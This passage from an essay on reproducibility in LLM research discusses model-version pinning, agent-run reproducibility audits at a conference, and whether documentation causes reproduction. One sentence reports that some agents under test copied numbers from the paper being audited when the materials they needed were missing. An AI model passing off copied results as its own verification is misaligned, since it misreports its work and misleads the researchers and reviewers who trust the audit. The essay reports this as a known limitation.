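Angermeir and colleagues looked for a similar pattern among their five studies and found no link between success and either a pinned model version or a badge. They list two studies as having pinned the version, one of which was partly reproducible. But they also write that the other, by Ahmed and colleagues, gave no specific version in its paper or code. If that is right, only one study pinned its model, and it was partly reproducible, as was one of the other four.

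Neither count is strong evidence, because five studies are too few to establish even a perfect link between pinning model versions and success. If two studies had pinned their models and exactly those two had succeeded, chance alone would still produce that match one time in ten, since there are ten ways to choose two studies out of five. The failure to find a link is therefore no reason to stop pinning versions.

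### AI agents that rerun papers

Reproduction studies are small mainly because they take so much work, and AI agents can now do some of it. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) used an agent to check 133 figures and tables in 36 papers accepted by the STAI-X 2026 conference.

The authors first completed a checklist with one row for each figure or table. For each one, they listed the script and command that produce it, the expected output and running time, how closely a rerun should match, and any part that outsiders couldn't reproduce. The agent then inspected the code, ran it where possible and compared the output with the paper. If it found a problem that the authors could reasonably fix, it drafted a request, which a person had to approve.

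The agent successfully checked 48 of the 133 results, but this 36% reproduction rate would be a misleading measure of how well the authors documented their work. In 68 of the 85 unsuccessful checks, the agent found no reason to ask the authors for anything. For example, a full experiment may be too expensive for a conference to repeat, or the data may be private. And three of the successful checks still led to a request for clarification or repair.

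After human review, the organisers raised 20 issues about ten papers, including missing code and differences between the code and the paper. The authors responded with corrections, extra files or explanations, and the reviewers closed all 20 issues, although they couldn't confirm full reproduction in every case. The conference would not publish a paper with an open issue, which gave authors a much stronger reason to respond than the unchecked form at *PLOS ONE* did. The outcome suggests that requests work when somebody follows them up, but there was no comparison group, so it isn't clear how many of the faults the authors would have corrected anyway.

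Automated checks also produce errors. Dong and colleagues report that agents tested on SocSci-Repro-Bench sometimes copied numbers from the paper being checked when the materials they needed were missing. The organisers of a project linked to the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning withdrew a claim that a result was wrong after finding that the rerun had compared times in different units. Another system, ArtifactCopilot, reached different conclusions when it repeated the same audit. An automated audit is itself a run of an LLM agent, so the people responsible for it should repeat it and keep its logs.

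They also need to say whether the agent only recalculated results from saved data or ran the experiments again.

### Good records or careful authors

Researchers who document their experiments thoroughly may also write better code, use larger samples and check their results more often. If so, their studies would reproduce more often even if nobody read the documentation. A journal that required the same documentation from careless researchers would then do little to make their studies more reproducible.

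Raff wrote to 50 papers' authors with questions about their work. Attempts to reproduce the work succeeded for 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and one of the 24 whose authors didn't. The replies may have supplied details that the papers lacked, which would mean that documentation makes an enormous difference. But authors who answer questions may also have done more careful work, and Raff suggests that a reply may have further motivated the person attempting the reproduction. The comparison can't separate these explanations. The comparison of studies with and without shared code has the same weakness, because authors chose whether to share it, and so does the evidence on preregistration.

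No experiment is needed to show that documentation affects reproducibility in extreme cases. If researchers identify their model only as "an LLM", nobody can rerun the study on the same model, however careful the original work was. It is still unclear how much a more complete record helps when a study already names its model and includes some prompts and code.

A better test would change the documentation and keep the study the same. Dong and colleagues did this with the ten papers that had received issues, running the audit repeatedly with either the authors' completed checklists or blank ones. The authors' answers affected which code the agent inspected or ran and whether it asked for corrections. Differences between careful and careless authors can't explain this, because the papers were identical. But the comparison measured how the agent conducted its audit, not whether more results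 reproduced, and it covered only papers in which the agent had already found problems.

Experiments that change one detail of a set-up provide further evidence. Fish and colleagues' pricing agents and Downes and colleagues' naming game both produced very different results when the researchers changed wording that a short summary could easily leave out. The same researchers ran both versions in each case, so a difference in care between teams can't explain the results. A second team without that detail could easily have obtained the wrong result.

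These experiments show that an omission can prevent reproduction, but not how often real omissions do. Six of the seven changes Downes and colleagues made had little effect. A long checklist may therefore include many details that rarely matter, and researchers often can't tell in advance which ones.

Researchers could measure the effect of documentation directly by assigning records at random. For example, 40 AI agents could each try to reproduce the pricing experiment, 20 with the weak record and 20 with the complete one. Suppose 18 agents with the complete record obtained an index between 0.26 and 0.34, compared with seven with the weak record. The record would almost certainly have caused the difference, because everything else about the study was the same. The researchers would have to remove the published index from both records, or the agents might copy it. They would also need to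 repeat the test with many other studies, since the result for one experiment could depend on which details its weak record leaves out.
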